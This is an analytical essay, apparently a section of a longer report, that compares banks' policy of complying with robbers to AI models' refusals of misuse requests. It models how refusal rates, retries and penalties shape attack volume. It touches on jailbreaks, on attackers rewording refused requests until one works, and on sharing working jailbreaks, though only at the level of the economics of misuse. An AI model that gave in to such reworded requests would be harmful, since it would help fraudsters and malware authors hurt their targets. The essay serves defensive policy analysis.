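# Whether institutional policies of non-resistance invite high-volume misuse of AI systems

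## What it means for an institution not to resist

A man passes a note across a bank counter demanding money, and the teller hands over the cash in the drawer. The teller is following instructions, since most banks tell staff to comply quickly with a robber. *Bank Robbery* (Weisel, 2007), a guide for American police departments, describes tellers doing so whether or not the robber shows a weapon. The instruction clearly helps protect the people in the branch at that moment, but it is harder to tell how it affects the next would-be robber, who has heard that a note is enough.

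Companies that run AI systems face a similar choice. People ask these systems for help with fraud, malware and worse, and they can ask in very large numbers. The system can help or decline, and the company can then leave the person's account alone or close it. Users will find out which the company does, and that may change how many of them ask for such help.

Here a *response policy* is a defender's settled rule for responding to attacks or to requests to assist misuse. The defender may be a bank, a shop or the provider of an AI model. *Non-resistance* is a response policy of giving attackers what they demand, or of not trying to stop an attack while it happens. A bank that tells every cashier to hand over money when robbed has such a policy, which robbers can learn, but a frightened cashier who does so on impulse does not. An AI model's responses are close to pure policy because the same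 model answers everybody. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

### During the attack and afterwards

An institution can give way to an attacker and still record and report the attack. In *Robbery Procedures*, a 2001 template policy for bank staff, Turner asks employees to "facilitate the robber's successful completion of the robbery" if they can. Turner also asks them to keep the demand note, remember what the robber touched, watch which way the robber leaves and set off the alarm once it is safe. Staff promise the robber that they won't call the police, but they do so once the robbery is over.

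The *immediate response* is what the defender does during the attempt, such as complying or refusing. The *later consequence* is what happens to the attacker afterwards, such as arrest or losing an account. Together, the two give four combinations.

| | Pursuit or penalty usually follows | Pursuit or penalty seldom follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender complies** | A bank whose tellers pay and whose robbers the police hunt | Some shops, where staff let the thief walk out and nobody follows up |
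| **Defender refuses** | An AI service that declines and closes the account | An AI model that only declines |

This grid is a reading aid, not a theory, and its cells are approximate. By Weisel's figures, police in the United States clear nearly 60 per cent of bank robberies, so many robbers still escape the later consequence. A shop with a rule against chasing thieves belongs in the right-hand column only if it also fails to report them, or if the police do not act on the report. The clearest example of an AI model that only declines is one that somebody has downloaded and runs at home, where there is no account to close.

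An AI service can resist misuse in more than one place. The model learns in training to decline certain requests. A *refusal* is when the model declines to do what a user asks, and a *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Classifiers* are separate programs that run alongside the model and screen its inputs or outputs for prohibited content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that work during the conversation. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the service can steer the answer by adding instructions to the standing text that the model reads before it responds. In a narrow set of cases, the service can stop the answer altogether. Steering can reduce the number of attempts that succeed, but users may never notice it, and it doesn't deter those who don't.

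An *account ban*, in which the provider closes a user's access for breaking its rules, comes afterwards and can be based on a pattern that no single message would reveal. Anthropic looks for such patterns by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. Its penalties range from warnings to account termination in severe cases. It also tries to stop people from opening fraudulent accounts, which banned users could otherwise use to return.

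### Crime as a matter of opportunity

Criminologists have spent decades studying the closely related problem of how a crime's setting affects how often it occurs. Three bodies of work overlap on this problem.

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson introduced routine activity theory in 1979. It holds that a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) point out that the guardian is usually someone other than a police officer, and that a neighbour or co-worker can often serve simply by being present. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, also counts locks and other security devices as guardians. Crime can therefore rise even if no more people are inclined to it, because targets multiply or guardians go away. A teller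 under orders to comply fits the theory awkwardly, because the teller still witnesses the crime but is no longer much of an obstacle to it.

The rational choice perspective, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed in the 1980s, starts from the offender's decision. *The Reasoning Criminal*, the collection they edited, stresses how far offenders think like everybody else. Felson and Clarke describe offenders as deciding quickly, with poor information and an eye on only a few benefits and risks at a time. The usual offender, they write, thinks less about eventual punishment than about the pleasures on offer or the risk of being stopped on the spot. If that is right, a bank that pays up at the counter and relies on the police afterwards has given up the stronger source of *deterrence* (attempts that people do not make because they expect failure, cost or punishment) and kept the weaker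 one. This generalisation is about typical offenders, though, and a crew planning an armed raid may well think further ahead.

*Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines situational prevention as changing the immediate environment of a highly specific form of crime so that the crime becomes more difficult and risky, or less rewarding and excusable. The aim is to forestall crimes rather than to detect and punish offenders. *25 Opportunity reducing techniques*, a teaching sheet from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), sorts the measures under five headings: effort, risks, rewards, provocations and excuses. Non-resistance limits what an institution can do to increase effort and risk, but the institution can still reduce rewards and provocations and remove excuses. For example, a bank whose tellers always hand over the money can reduce the reward for robbery by keeping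 very little cash in the drawer.

The heading on provocations comes partly from Richard Wortley's objection that situations can create the wish to offend as well as the chance. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) sets out the objection at length. Hard, visible defences may provoke people. Settings may also weaken moral restraint, and one of Wortley's examples is the thought that stealing from department stores hurts nobody because they have insurance. The first point favours non-resistance, because resistance could inflame a robber who came only for money, but the second counts against it, because a shop that openly lets thieves go could make the excuse easier to believe. Cornish and Clarke accept that such effects exist but doubt that they account for most crime.

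Easy targets may add to the total amount of crime or only draw it from elsewhere. Clarke argues in a later paper that removing opportunity should reduce crime if opportunity causes it, but should lead to *displacement*, the movement of attacks to another target, place or method, if opportunity decides only when and where crime happens. Felson and Clarke argue that opportunity is a cause, and their most striking evidence is about suicide. As suppliers removed carbon monoxide from British household gas, suicides by gas in England and Wales fell from 2,637 in 1958 to 23 in 1975, and total suicides fell from 5,298 to 3,693. Suicides by other methods rose by about 1,000, so some displacement may have occurred, but it was far from complete.

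### Three views of compliance

People who hold that known compliance attracts attacks can cite Felson and Clarke, who argue that a shop that makes theft easy causes more of it, because more people steal and each thief becomes more efficient. Success may also bring the same offender back, which is one source of *repeat victimisation*, the tendency of attackers to return to a target that has already been attacked. The best example for this view is a police sting in which American police opened storefronts that bought stolen goods, then arrested the sellers. When Robert Langworthy and James LeBeau mapped car thefts around one of these storefronts, they found that it had at least drawn crime to the area. It may also have produced extra thefts by giving thieves a ready market. In the terms of the grid, the police complied and then pursued. But the thieves knew only that the storefront would buy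 their goods, whereas bank robbers know that the police will pursue them, so the sting is a better guide to a shop that never follows up than to a bank.

The same worry appears in AI policy. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, generally favours judgement over fixed rules, but makes an exception for cases where a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation".

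Even if all this is true, the response policy may have only a small effect on the volume of misuse. Weisel attributes increases in bank robbery to more branches, longer opening hours, the money available, and low risk, to which employee compliance is only one contributor. Felson and Clarke report that, as burglary rose in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, the best predictor of each year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year. Householders had not become more lenient towards burglars, but televisions had become easier to carry and more homes stood empty during the day. By analogy, the volume of AI misuse would depend mainly on what the models can do and how many people have access to them.

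An institution can also defend compliance while conceding that it attracts some misuse. A bank may expect its rule against resisting robbers to bring in a few more of them and keep the rule anyway, because it would rather lose money than see an employee shot. Anthropic reasons similarly about its model, Claude, which it asks to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm. Claude can grant others even if most of the senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the remaining users is large.

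The exercise assumes that the thousand senders stay the same. If people learn which requests the model grants, next month's thousand may include more who mean harm, and a policy that looked right for the old mixture may no longer be right. The likely size of that shift is an empirical question, and the best test would be an institution that changed its response while the reward for attacking it stayed the same. Even a clear result would not settle whether the institution should comply, because that also depends on the downsides of resisting.

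### Attempts, successes and harm

*Attack volume* is the number of attempts in a period, whether or not they succeed. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that give the attacker what he or she sought. Neither is the same as harm, which can be written, for a given period, as

H = A × (s × h + c)

where A is the attack volume, s the success rate, h the average harm done by a success, and c the average harm that an attempt causes regardless of success, such as injury to a bystander.

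A response policy can push the numbers of robberies, successes and injuries in different directions. Suppose a bank that complies with robbers suffers 100 robberies a year, of which 90 succeed and 2 leave somebody injured. When it switches to resistance, robberies fall to 60 and successes to 30, so robbers get much less money, but 6 robberies leave somebody injured.

An AI model's refusals can also increase the number of attempts without changing the number of successes. A person who gets an answer at once makes one attempt. If the model refuses and the person rewords the request until it works on the twentieth try, the number of attempts rises twentyfold and the success rate drops to 5 per cent, but there is still only one success. A provider that counted only attempts would think refusal had made matters much worse.

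### From the bank counter to the AI service

Evidence from banks and shops can inform decisions about AI, but four differences get in the way.

Someone trying to misuse an AI service can type a request in seconds and use software to send thousands. If a request fails, the sender usually loses a little time and may learn what to change in the next message. A bank robber, by contrast, has to turn up in person, and by Weisel's figures police arrest about 15 per cent of robbers at the scene.

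Identification is weaker for Claude than for a bank, where tellers and cameras record a face. Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves or their intentions, and a banned user may come back under another name. Anonymity seems to have increased the misuse of older technology too. Clarke reports that obscene phone calls in New Jersey seem to have fallen substantially after the introduction of Caller-ID, which threatened callers' anonymity.

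An AI service also consists of many identical copies. A bank teller's misjudgement affects only one window, but a jailbreak that works in one conversation has a good chance of working in the next, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that a model's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". However, the provider can also fix every copy it runs with a single repair. Banks have a milder version of the problem because their standard layouts and routines let a robber who has seen one branch predict the others.

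Finally, an AI model's refusal doesn't endanger staff or customers. Banks tell tellers to comply with robbers mainly because resistance might get an employee or a customer hurt. When a model declines to write malware, the people in danger are the malware's eventual targets. Refusal does deprive honest users of the help they would have had from the same answer, and Anthropic counts this as a real loss, telling Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. Anyone who wants to defend compliance by an AI model therefore has to argue from the value of that help, since the bank's safety argument doesn't apply.

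## How an expected response enters an attacker's decision

Economists usually treat crime as a choice that people make for much the same reasons as they choose a job. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), argued that a person commits an offence when its expected utility (how well off it leaves the person on average, allowing for the risks) is higher than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. Ehrlich (1996), in *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses*, traces the subject back to Adam Smith and to William Paley, who in 1785 analysed why the likelihood and severity of punishment differ from crime to crime.

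Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offender gains, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction, and U the utility of a given sum to the offender. Raising p or f makes the offence less attractive, so people commit fewer offences. Becker thought that nearly all theories of crime agreed on this direction, though the fall might be large or negligible. Legal earnings matter too, and so do the penalties for competing crimes, which means that tougher treatment of one offence may displace people into another.

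In Becker's formula, the offender gets the money, Y, whether or not a court convicts. This fits a bank whose tellers always pay, but when an AI model refuses, the person asking may get nothing, so the formula needs a separate probability of success.

### Refusal, retries and penalties

Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds, g the value of a success to the attacker, and k the effort of each attempt plus the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. A defender's immediate response mainly affects s, and later punishment affects k.

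If each attempt costs k and has probability s of working, someone who keeps trying until one works will make 1/s attempts on average, at an expected cost of k/s. The attack is worth starting only if the gain from success, g, exceeds k/s. Suppose a fraudster wants one convincing fake email from a bank, each request costs $1 in effort and risk, and the AI model complies with one request in ten. The email will cost about $10 on average, so it is worth requesting if the fraudster expects to make $50 from it, but not $5. A failed request doesn't change this calculation, because the next one costs the same and is just as likely to work. Under these assumptions, nobody who starts gives up before succeeding.

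People differ in how much they would gain. Suppose that g follows an exponential distribution with mean m, in which small gains are common and large ones rare. The share of potential attackers whose gain exceeds k/s is then e^(−k/(sm)). All of them eventually succeed, and each makes 1/s attempts on average, so that

attempts per potential attacker = (1/s) × e^(−k/(sm))

successes per potential attacker = e^(−k/(sm))

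The first four rows of the table set the cost of an attempt at a tenth of the average gain. The last row triples that cost.

| Success rate (s) | Cost of an attempt relative to the average gain (k/m) | Attempts per potential attacker | Share of potential attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.68 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.007 |
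| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

When a defender moves from complying with everyone to refusing nine attempts in ten, attempts roughly quadruple and successes fall by more than half. Refusal discourages some people and makes the others try more often. If gains are exponentially distributed, the extra retries outweigh the discouragement until s falls to k/m, which is 0.1 here. Below that value, attempts fall quickly.

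Two very different policies can therefore produce the same attack volume. Potential attackers make an average of about 0.90 attempts each both when every attempt succeeds and when only 2.7 per cent succeed. In the first case, 90 of every hundred potential attackers succeed, compared with about 2 in the second.

Penalties reduce attacks much more when the defender also refuses. Tripling k when s is 0.1 cuts attempts from 3.68 to 0.50 and successes from 0.37 to 0.05. Under full compliance, the same increase cuts successes only from 0.90 to 0.74. This is because an attacker who needs ten attempts risks punishment ten times, whereas a robber who always gets the money at the first bank risks it once.

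Fewer successes don't always mean less harm. Putting the model into the formula H = A × (s × h + c) gives

H = e^(−k/(sm)) × (h + c/s)

Suppose a successful attack does 1 unit of harm and every attempt does another 0.5 whether or not it succeeds, as when a robber terrifies the people in a branch. With k/m at 0.1, harm per potential attacker is 1.36 under full compliance, 2.21 when one attempt in ten succeeds, and 0.18 when one in fifty does. A bank would therefore do worst with resistance strong enough to make robbers try again but too weak to deter them. The problem hardly arises for an AI model, since a refused request for malware injures nobody. Becker likewise wanted to minimise the total loss from crime, including the cost of catching and punishing offenders, and accepted that the best policy would not prevent every crime.

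### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that attackers know s, that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt, and that each attacker wants only one success.

People act on the success rate they expect, which may be out of date. Suppose a defender cuts s from 0.5 to 0.1 and nobody notices. The same 82 per cent of potential attackers would still attack. If they all persisted until they succeeded, there would be 8.2 attempts per potential attacker, and 82 per cent of potential attackers would succeed. If everybody knew the true rate, those figures would be 3.68 attempts and 37 per cent. In practice many would get discouraged and stop, which the model doesn't allow for. Even so, much of the benefit of refusal may depend on people hearing about it.

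Attackers can also be wrong about penalties. In Milan, two police forces swap districts at shift changes four times a day, and some patrol cars leave their areas to change crews at headquarters. Mastrobuoni (2015), in *Police Disruption and Performance*, studied all the robberies of businesses in the city between January 2009 and June 2011 and found that the likelihood of an arrest fell by 30 per cent around these changes. The whole effect came from robberies far from headquarters, so a robber who knew about it would have picked a distant shop at the right time, but Mastrobuoni found no sign that robbers did this. The gaps were short and hard to predict, whereas a bank's standing instruction to its tellers is far easier to learn. Still, attackers can't respond to a weakness in later penalties until they notice it.

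Attempts are often not independent either. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a rising chance of success, so k/s overstates the cost of the attack. Some requests may almost never work while others nearly always do, in which case the average success rate describes neither. Attackers also share what they find, so once one of them has a working jailbreak, others can copy it at almost no cost until the provider fixes the fault. The cost of finding that first jailbreak is roughly a real-world k/s, and Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Leaderboard* that it varies more than a hundredfold between leading AI models.

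Published measures of jailbreaking can't simply be substituted for s. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack eventually works. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticises this measure for counting a success on the first query the same as one that takes every allowed query, and proposes a score that gives less credit for successes that took more steps. For example, if each query has a 10 per cent chance of working and the attacker may send 20, the attack succeeds on 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent, of requests. A defender who mistook that figure for the chance per query would greatly underestimate the attacker's effort, which averages ten queries per success.

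The assumption that each attacker stops after one success matters most for high-volume misuse. Someone who wants a single set of instructions stops after getting it, but a spammer wants as many messages as possible and will keep asking while each request is worthwhile. Suppose that everyone who finds an attempt worthwhile makes ten a month, regardless of how many succeed. Monthly attempts per potential attacker then fall as refusal tightens, from 9.0 under full compliance to 8.2 when half succeed and 3.7 when a tenth do. Successes fall much faster, from 9.0 to 4.1 to 0.37. Refusal can therefore increase attempts by people who need one answer while reducing attempts by people who want thousands. A provider that saw attempts jump after tightening its refusals would have some reason to think it was dealing mostly with people who need one answer.

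When offenders repeat their crimes, arrest can reduce crime even if it deters nobody. A robber in custody can't rob anyone on the street, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. In a rough calculation for Milan, Mastrobuoni attributes two-thirds of the effect of policing on robbery to incapacitation and one-third to deterrence. If that is even close to right, a model that treats arrest only as a risk the attacker weighs omits most of arrest's effect on attack volume.

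### The people who ask depend on the answer

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's exercise of imagining everyone who might plausibly send Claude a given message. In one example, someone asks which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Anthropic thinks Claude can probably answer, because most people asking are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find. It wants Claude to be more hesitant about a request for detailed instructions for making such gases at home, because that request is more clearly for something harmful.

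Suppose 990 honest people send a message, and each gains 1 unit from a helpful answer. A few misusers send the same message, and each does 50 units of harm if the model helps. With 10 misusers, helping produces a net benefit of 990 − 500 = 490 units, so the model should help. With 20 or more, the harm exceeds the benefit, so the model should refuse. With 30, for example, helping produces a net loss of 1,500 − 990 = 510 units.

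The retry calculation suggests how far the number of misusers could shift with the policy. Suppose there are 33 potential misusers whose gains and costs match the first rows of the table. About 30 of them will make a request if the model always helps, but only about 12 will if it helps one time in ten. A company that refuses most of these requests might study its records, correctly count 12 misusers, and calculate that helping everybody would bring a net benefit of 390 units. But that count covers only the people who ask a model that usually refuses. If the company changed its policy and people found out, 30 misusers would ask, and the benefit would become a loss of 510 units.

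This also makes refusal hard to sustain. Once refusal has deterred most misusers, helping looks attractive again, so the policy keeps working only if the company is committed to it. An honest user who is only mildly curious may also give up after one refusal, while a determined fraudster rewords the request, leaving a higher proportion of misusers among the remaining senders.

The shift will vary in size with the request. An answer about household chemicals should attract few additional misusers, since they can already find it online, and those who do come would mostly have got the information anyway. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh this counterfactual impact, meaning the difference its help makes compared with what would have happened without it. The shift is likely to be larger for help that is valuable to criminals and hard to get elsewhere, such as working malware for a particular system.

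A generous reading of Anthropic's advice already covers the problem, because the people who would plausibly send a message include those whom a helpful answer attracts. But Claude could hardly estimate from one conversation how many people a helpful answer attracts. The provider can compare requests before and after a change in policy. It would have to count people as well as messages, because in the example the 12 misusers who face a model that refuses nine times in ten send about 120 requests between them.

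### Italian bank robbers and the extra minute

All of this supposes that attackers weigh gains against risks. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2018), in *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison*, looked for evidence of this in how long robbers stay inside a bank. Each extra minute brings more cash but also raises the chance that the police will arrive.

The data came from the Italian Banking Association and covered robberies between 2005 and 2007. After each robbery, the branch manager filled in a form with details including its exact duration, the amount stolen, the weapons and the number of robbers. The sample contained 4,969 robberies and excluded those that lasted more than half an hour or had missing information. The average robbery took a little over four minutes and yielded about €16,000, or €8,700 per robber. Robbers got at least some money 92 per cent of the time, and police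 made an arrest in 6.6 per cent of cases.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers assume that a robber leaves when another minute is no longer worth the risk. At that moment

y = λ × (y × t + D)

where y is the haul per minute, t the number of minutes spent inside, λ the chance per minute that the police arrive, and D the sum that the robber would pay to avoid prison. The left side is the gain from one more minute. The right side is the chance of arrest in that minute multiplied by what the robber would lose, which is the cash collected so far and D. The authors estimated y and λ from features of the robbery and the branch, with an allowance for differences in skill between robbers, and then solved for D. For example, a robber who could take €2,000 a minute, faced a 1 per cent chance of arrest each minute and left after four minutes would have a D of €192,000.

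On these estimates, the median robber would pay between €67,000 and €130,000 to avoid each year in prison, depending on the assumptions. That is believable, because Mastrobuoni and Rivers calculate that someone robbing banks at a typical rate could make about €75,000 a year. More skilful robbers took more money, ran less risk of arrest and had more to lose from prison. Robbers also seem to have weighed the penalties when choosing their methods. In court records from Piedmont, carrying a gun appears to have lengthened a robber's sentence by 30 to 40 per cent, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for wearing a mask. In the national data, 43 per cent of robberies involved masks and only 15 per cent firearms, though guns may simply have been harder to get.

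The study is, however, a weak test of whether robbers weigh risks minute by minute, because it assumes that they do and then works out what they must think of prison. Its estimates also depend little on when each robber left. Solving the equation for D gives y × (1/λ − t). Police caught robbers inside the bank in about 4 per cent of these robberies, or roughly 1 per cent a minute, so 1/λ is around 100 minutes. Two otherwise identical robbers who left after two minutes and eight minutes would have D values of 98 and 92 minutes' worth of cash. The estimates therefore mostly reflect how much robbers took and how often the police came, and provide little evidence about whether robbers chose the right moment to leave.

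The same feature produces an implausibly strong response to punishment. According to Mastrobuoni and Rivers, sentences only 3 per cent longer would reduce the best time to spend in the bank to zero in half of the robberies, if robbers discount future years in prison at about the rate found in other research on Italian offenders. In *Everybody Stay Cool, This Is a Robbery*, an earlier version based on much the same data, Mastrobuoni (2009) let the risk of arrest rise with time and estimated the necessary increase at up to 32 per cent. That version also allowed negative values of D, which would mean that robbers wanted to go to prison, and it produced them in 10 per cent of the robberies. The later version rules out negative values by modelling the logarithm of D.

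Attack volume depends more on the decision to enter the bank than on the decision to leave, and the estimates explain the decision to enter poorly. The median value of D for a whole sentence is about €285,000 in the main model. Multiplied by a 6.6 per cent chance of arrest, that gives an expected penalty of nearly €19,000, more than twice the average haul per robber, so robbery would not be worth it for the money alone. Mastrobuoni and Rivers calculate that robbers must on average get at least €12,800 worth of some other benefit from it, and suggest that this may be the rush of committing a violent crime. Robbers could equally be underestimating the risk of arrest, or the estimates of D could be too high.

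The delay before punishment is another reason to expect longer sentences to deter weakly. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite their own earlier finding that Italian offenders weigh a penalty one year away at about 74 per cent of the same penalty today. At that rate, doubling a sentence from three years to six makes it only about 40 per cent worse to the offender, while doubling the chance of arrest doubles the expected penalty. Becker instead explained offenders' seemingly stronger response to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity by saying that they enjoy risk. On either explanation, a bank that complies and relies on later punishment needs the police to catch robbers often, because harsh sentences are a poor substitute for frequent arrests.

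The sample also contains only people who had decided to rob a bank, as Mastrobuoni and Rivers acknowledge. It leaves out people deterred by the risk of prison, whom a more lenient policy might bring in. More than two-thirds of the robbers in the Piedmont court records had earlier convictions for similar crimes, and they probably knew the odds better than the amateurs who are thought to commit most American bank robberies.

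## Bank robbery when tellers are told to comply

Police in the United States recorded 847 bank robberies in 1965, 3,517 in 1975 and around 8,800 a year by the early 2000s. Weisel attributes the increase to more branches, longer hours, the money available, and the training of staff to comply, which makes robberies quick and low-risk.

More than two-thirds of robberies are over within three minutes. In many of them the robber waits in line, passes a note and walks out before the other customers notice anything.

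About 10 per cent of robberies fail. According to FBI figures in Claims Journal (2009), thieves got money in 93 per cent of the bank crimes reported in the last quarter of 2008. The success rate (s in the earlier calculations) is therefore about 0.9, so few robbers need a second attempt.

The risk to a robber is low in the branch but not afterwards. Police solve about a third of bank robberies on the same day and roughly 60 per cent eventually. One arrest often solves several robberies, so the chance of arrest for each robbery is lower. Weisel reports that federal courts convict 93 per cent of the bank robbers they try, and that about 80 per cent of convicted robbers go to prison, for an average of 137 months. If the chance of arrest is 20 per cent, a robber can expect about 20 months in prison for a haul of around $4,000. But robbing a compliant bank seems safer to most robbers than it is,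 because they don't think the police will catch them. Weisel reports that they also overestimate the money and don't know the sentences.

### When compliance became the rule

Compliance could help explain the rise in robberies only if it was spreading, or becoming better known, during those years, and there is little sign of either. In a 1968 study, Camp questioned 132 convicted bank robbers. According to *The Robbery of Financial Institutions* (Baumer and Carrington, 1986), the robbers thought banks had enough money and were unlikely to resist. They evidently expected compliance before the federal government had issued any rules about it.

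Congress passed the Bank Protection Act the same year. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation P*, which put the Act into effect for some banks in January 1969, included an appendix on how employees should act during a robbery. By 1980 a training package for bank staff, *Bank Robbery*, urged them to be calm, polite and cooperative. A contributor to *Former Appendix B Security Program*, a discussion among bankers, recalls that regulators dropped the appendix in 1991. According to BankersOnline, the revised rules let each bank's security officer decide what to teach.

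Banks have kept the policy anyway. Adam Hoogland, chief of the FBI's Violent Crime Unit, says in American Banker's *US bank robberies at new low* that almost every bank policy he has seen is to "let the bank robber do what they need to do". Because hardly any banks have a different policy, the effect of compliance on the number of robberies is very hard to measure, and no published study appears to have isolated it.

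### Notes and guns

Compliance may affect the kind of robbery more than the number. If a note is enough, people can rob a bank without a gun, an accomplice or much of a plan. Weisel's figures fit this idea. Lone offenders commit nearly 80 per cent of bank robberies, up to 72 per cent of robbers are unarmed, and about 60 per cent don't wear a disguise. Robbers displayed weapons in half of American bank robberies in 1980 but in 30 per cent in 2000. Pinkerton, a security company that draws on FBI data, reports that between 2019 and 2023 robbers displayed or used a gun in about 14 per cent of bank robberies and passed a note in 58 per cent.

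Weisel calls most of these robbers amateurs and contrasts them with professionals, who work in armed teams, take over the whole branch and usually leave by car. Amateurs tend to strike around midday, when they can blend in with customers, while professionals prefer opening time, when there are fewer people to control.

Baumer and Carrington studied all 223 robberies of banks and savings institutions in Indiana between January 1982 and June 1984, and sorted them by the number of robbers and whether anyone saw a weapon.

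| Type of robbery | Share of robberies | Median haul | Money recovered | Robberies solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robber, no weapon seen | 34% | $1,637 | 28% | 78% |
| One robber, weapon seen | 44% | $3,589 | 22% | 78% |
| Armed team | 22% | $6,486 | 7% | 79% |

"Unarmed" robbers usually still make threats. In Indiana, 86 per cent of the lone robbers who showed no weapon claimed to have one. Tellers can't safely test such a claim, so under a policy of compliance a bluff works about as reliably as a gun. Only 4 of the 76 robbers who showed no weapon left with nothing, compared with 9 of the 147 individuals and teams who showed one. Robbers who showed a gun did get more money, though, so they still have a reason to carry one under a policy of compliance.

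Weisel also reports that nearly a third of robberies by unarmed lone offenders fail, but this figure comes from Australian research and doesn't fit the American data. If even half of American robbers were alone and unarmed and a third of that group failed, the overall failure rate would be at least 17 per cent.

Gun laws may also explain the fall in visible weapons. Under American federal guidelines, a weapon can add five years to a robber's sentence, and Weisel thinks stiffer penalties may have reduced armed robbery. Both explanations could be true, since a robber who can succeed without a gun can easily avoid the extra years.

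Amateurs and professionals would probably react differently if banks stopped complying. A lone robber with a note has few options when a teller refuses, whereas an armed team can make more forceful threats. Weisel warns that measures that deter amateurs may make violence by professionals more likely. None of the Indiana robberies by lone robbers without a visible weapon involved violence. Compliance may therefore increase the number of attempts while reducing the average harm per attempt, if it attracts robbers with notes and gives armed robbers less reason to use their guns.

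### Branches that robbers return to

Bank robbery is concentrated in a minority of branches. In Washington, D.C., nearly half of all branches were not robbed over ten years, while 12 per cent were robbed five or more times and accounted for over a third of all robberies. In Seattle, 63 per cent of the branches robbed over four and a half years were robbed more than once.

Robbers may return to a branch because they succeeded there. They already know the layout and how the staff react, and Weisel reports that a repeat is particularly likely if the robber found the crime easy. If this is the main cause of repeat robberies, compliance contributes to them. But different robbers may instead choose the same branch because something about it is attractive, such as a good escape route. In that case, complying with one robber does not cause the next robbery.

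Baumer and Carrington's data support both explanations to some extent. They compared the 163 offices robbed during their study period with 195 that were not. Offices robbed in the previous three years had 18 times the odds of another robbery. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The ratio fell to about 3 after the researchers adjusted for city size, whether the office was a branch or a headquarters, visible security such as window bars on neighbouring businesses, and how afraid the interviewee would be to walk nearby at night.

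Much of the original difference therefore came from the type of office and its surroundings. The remaining threefold difference could reflect what robbers learn from success, or features of the offices that attract robbers but that the researchers didn't include. But the adjustment may have gone too far. Baumer and Carrington point out that an earlier robbery may itself make staff afraid of the area, so adjusting for fear could hide part of its effect.

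The timing of repeat robberies gives some support to the idea that robbers learn from earlier ones. At least a third of repeats happen within two months of the previous robbery. If a branch's risk stayed constant at an average of one robbery a year, only about 15 per cent of repeats would come that soon. However, studies that follow branches for only a year or two miss many of the later repeats, so they overstate the share that come early.

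A better test would compare how often robbers return after successful and failed robberies. If success encourages them to return, repeats should be more common after successes, although Weisel notes that robbers also come back to complete a failed attempt. Even a clear difference would not prove that resistance reduces the total number of robberies, because a robber who fails at one branch can try another.

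Weisel found no evidence for the belief that news of successful robberies attracts copycats. This counts a little against the idea that advertising compliance brings in new robbers, though most would-be robbers may already know about the policy.

### SafeCatch in Seattle

In 2006, after a rise in robberies, Larry Carr of the FBI's Seattle office developed a training programme for bank staff called SafeCatch. *SafeCatch* (Seibert, 2009) describes a "Safe" part, which aims to deter robbers before they make a demand, and a "Catch" part for use afterwards. *Be nice to bank robbers* (Radil, 2007) reports the script Carr recommended for greeting somebody in a hat and sunglasses. The employee says hello, offers to help at the new accounts desk, asks the visitor to remove the hat and glasses and show identification, and then walks away to give the visitor time to think. Carr said a robber would probably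 leave.

By 2009 Carr had trained about 3,000 employees at 400 branches in Washington State. Seattle had 51 per cent fewer bank robberies in 2008 than its average for the decade, according to *Operation Safecatch* (Pilcher, 2009). Pilcher also writes that the FBI had found compliance might be contributing to robberies.

SafeCatch doesn't really test that claim, because its greetings are meant to deter robbers before anyone demands money, and a bank can use them while still having tellers comply with every robber. Weisel, writing before these results, was doubtful about training staff to spot suspicious behaviour, since few robbers visit a branch beforehand and amateurs try to look like customers. Weisel was more hopeful about greeters, who were part of a package of measures that substantially reduced robberies at a Canadian bank.

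The 51 per cent figure is also weak evidence that the training worked, because it has no comparison group. Bank crimes nationwide fell by 16 per cent between 2006 and 2008, from 7,272 to 6,105. A few prolific robbers can greatly change one city's total, so arresting them can make whatever programme is running at the time look successful. Seattle Weekly reported that the FBI credited both SafeCatch and its partnerships with local police.

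Carr also started the programme after a bad period, and more ordinary years tend to follow unusually bad ones even if nobody does anything. This regression to the mean would explain a return to the average but not a fall to half of it, so something else probably reduced robberies in Seattle. If it was the training, the reduction should have grown as more branches were trained. But Carr was already reporting about half the usual number of robberies in the spring of 2007, early in the programme.

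Some promoters of SafeCatch had a commercial interest in it. Seibert worked for EHS Design, an architecture firm that offered SafeCatch branch designs. The firm's *SafeCatch Architecture & Planning Information* (2008) describes part of the evidence as anecdotal. A fair test would have been to train a random half of the branches, compare them with the other half, and check whether robberies rose at nearby banks.

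### The rise and fall of American bank robbery

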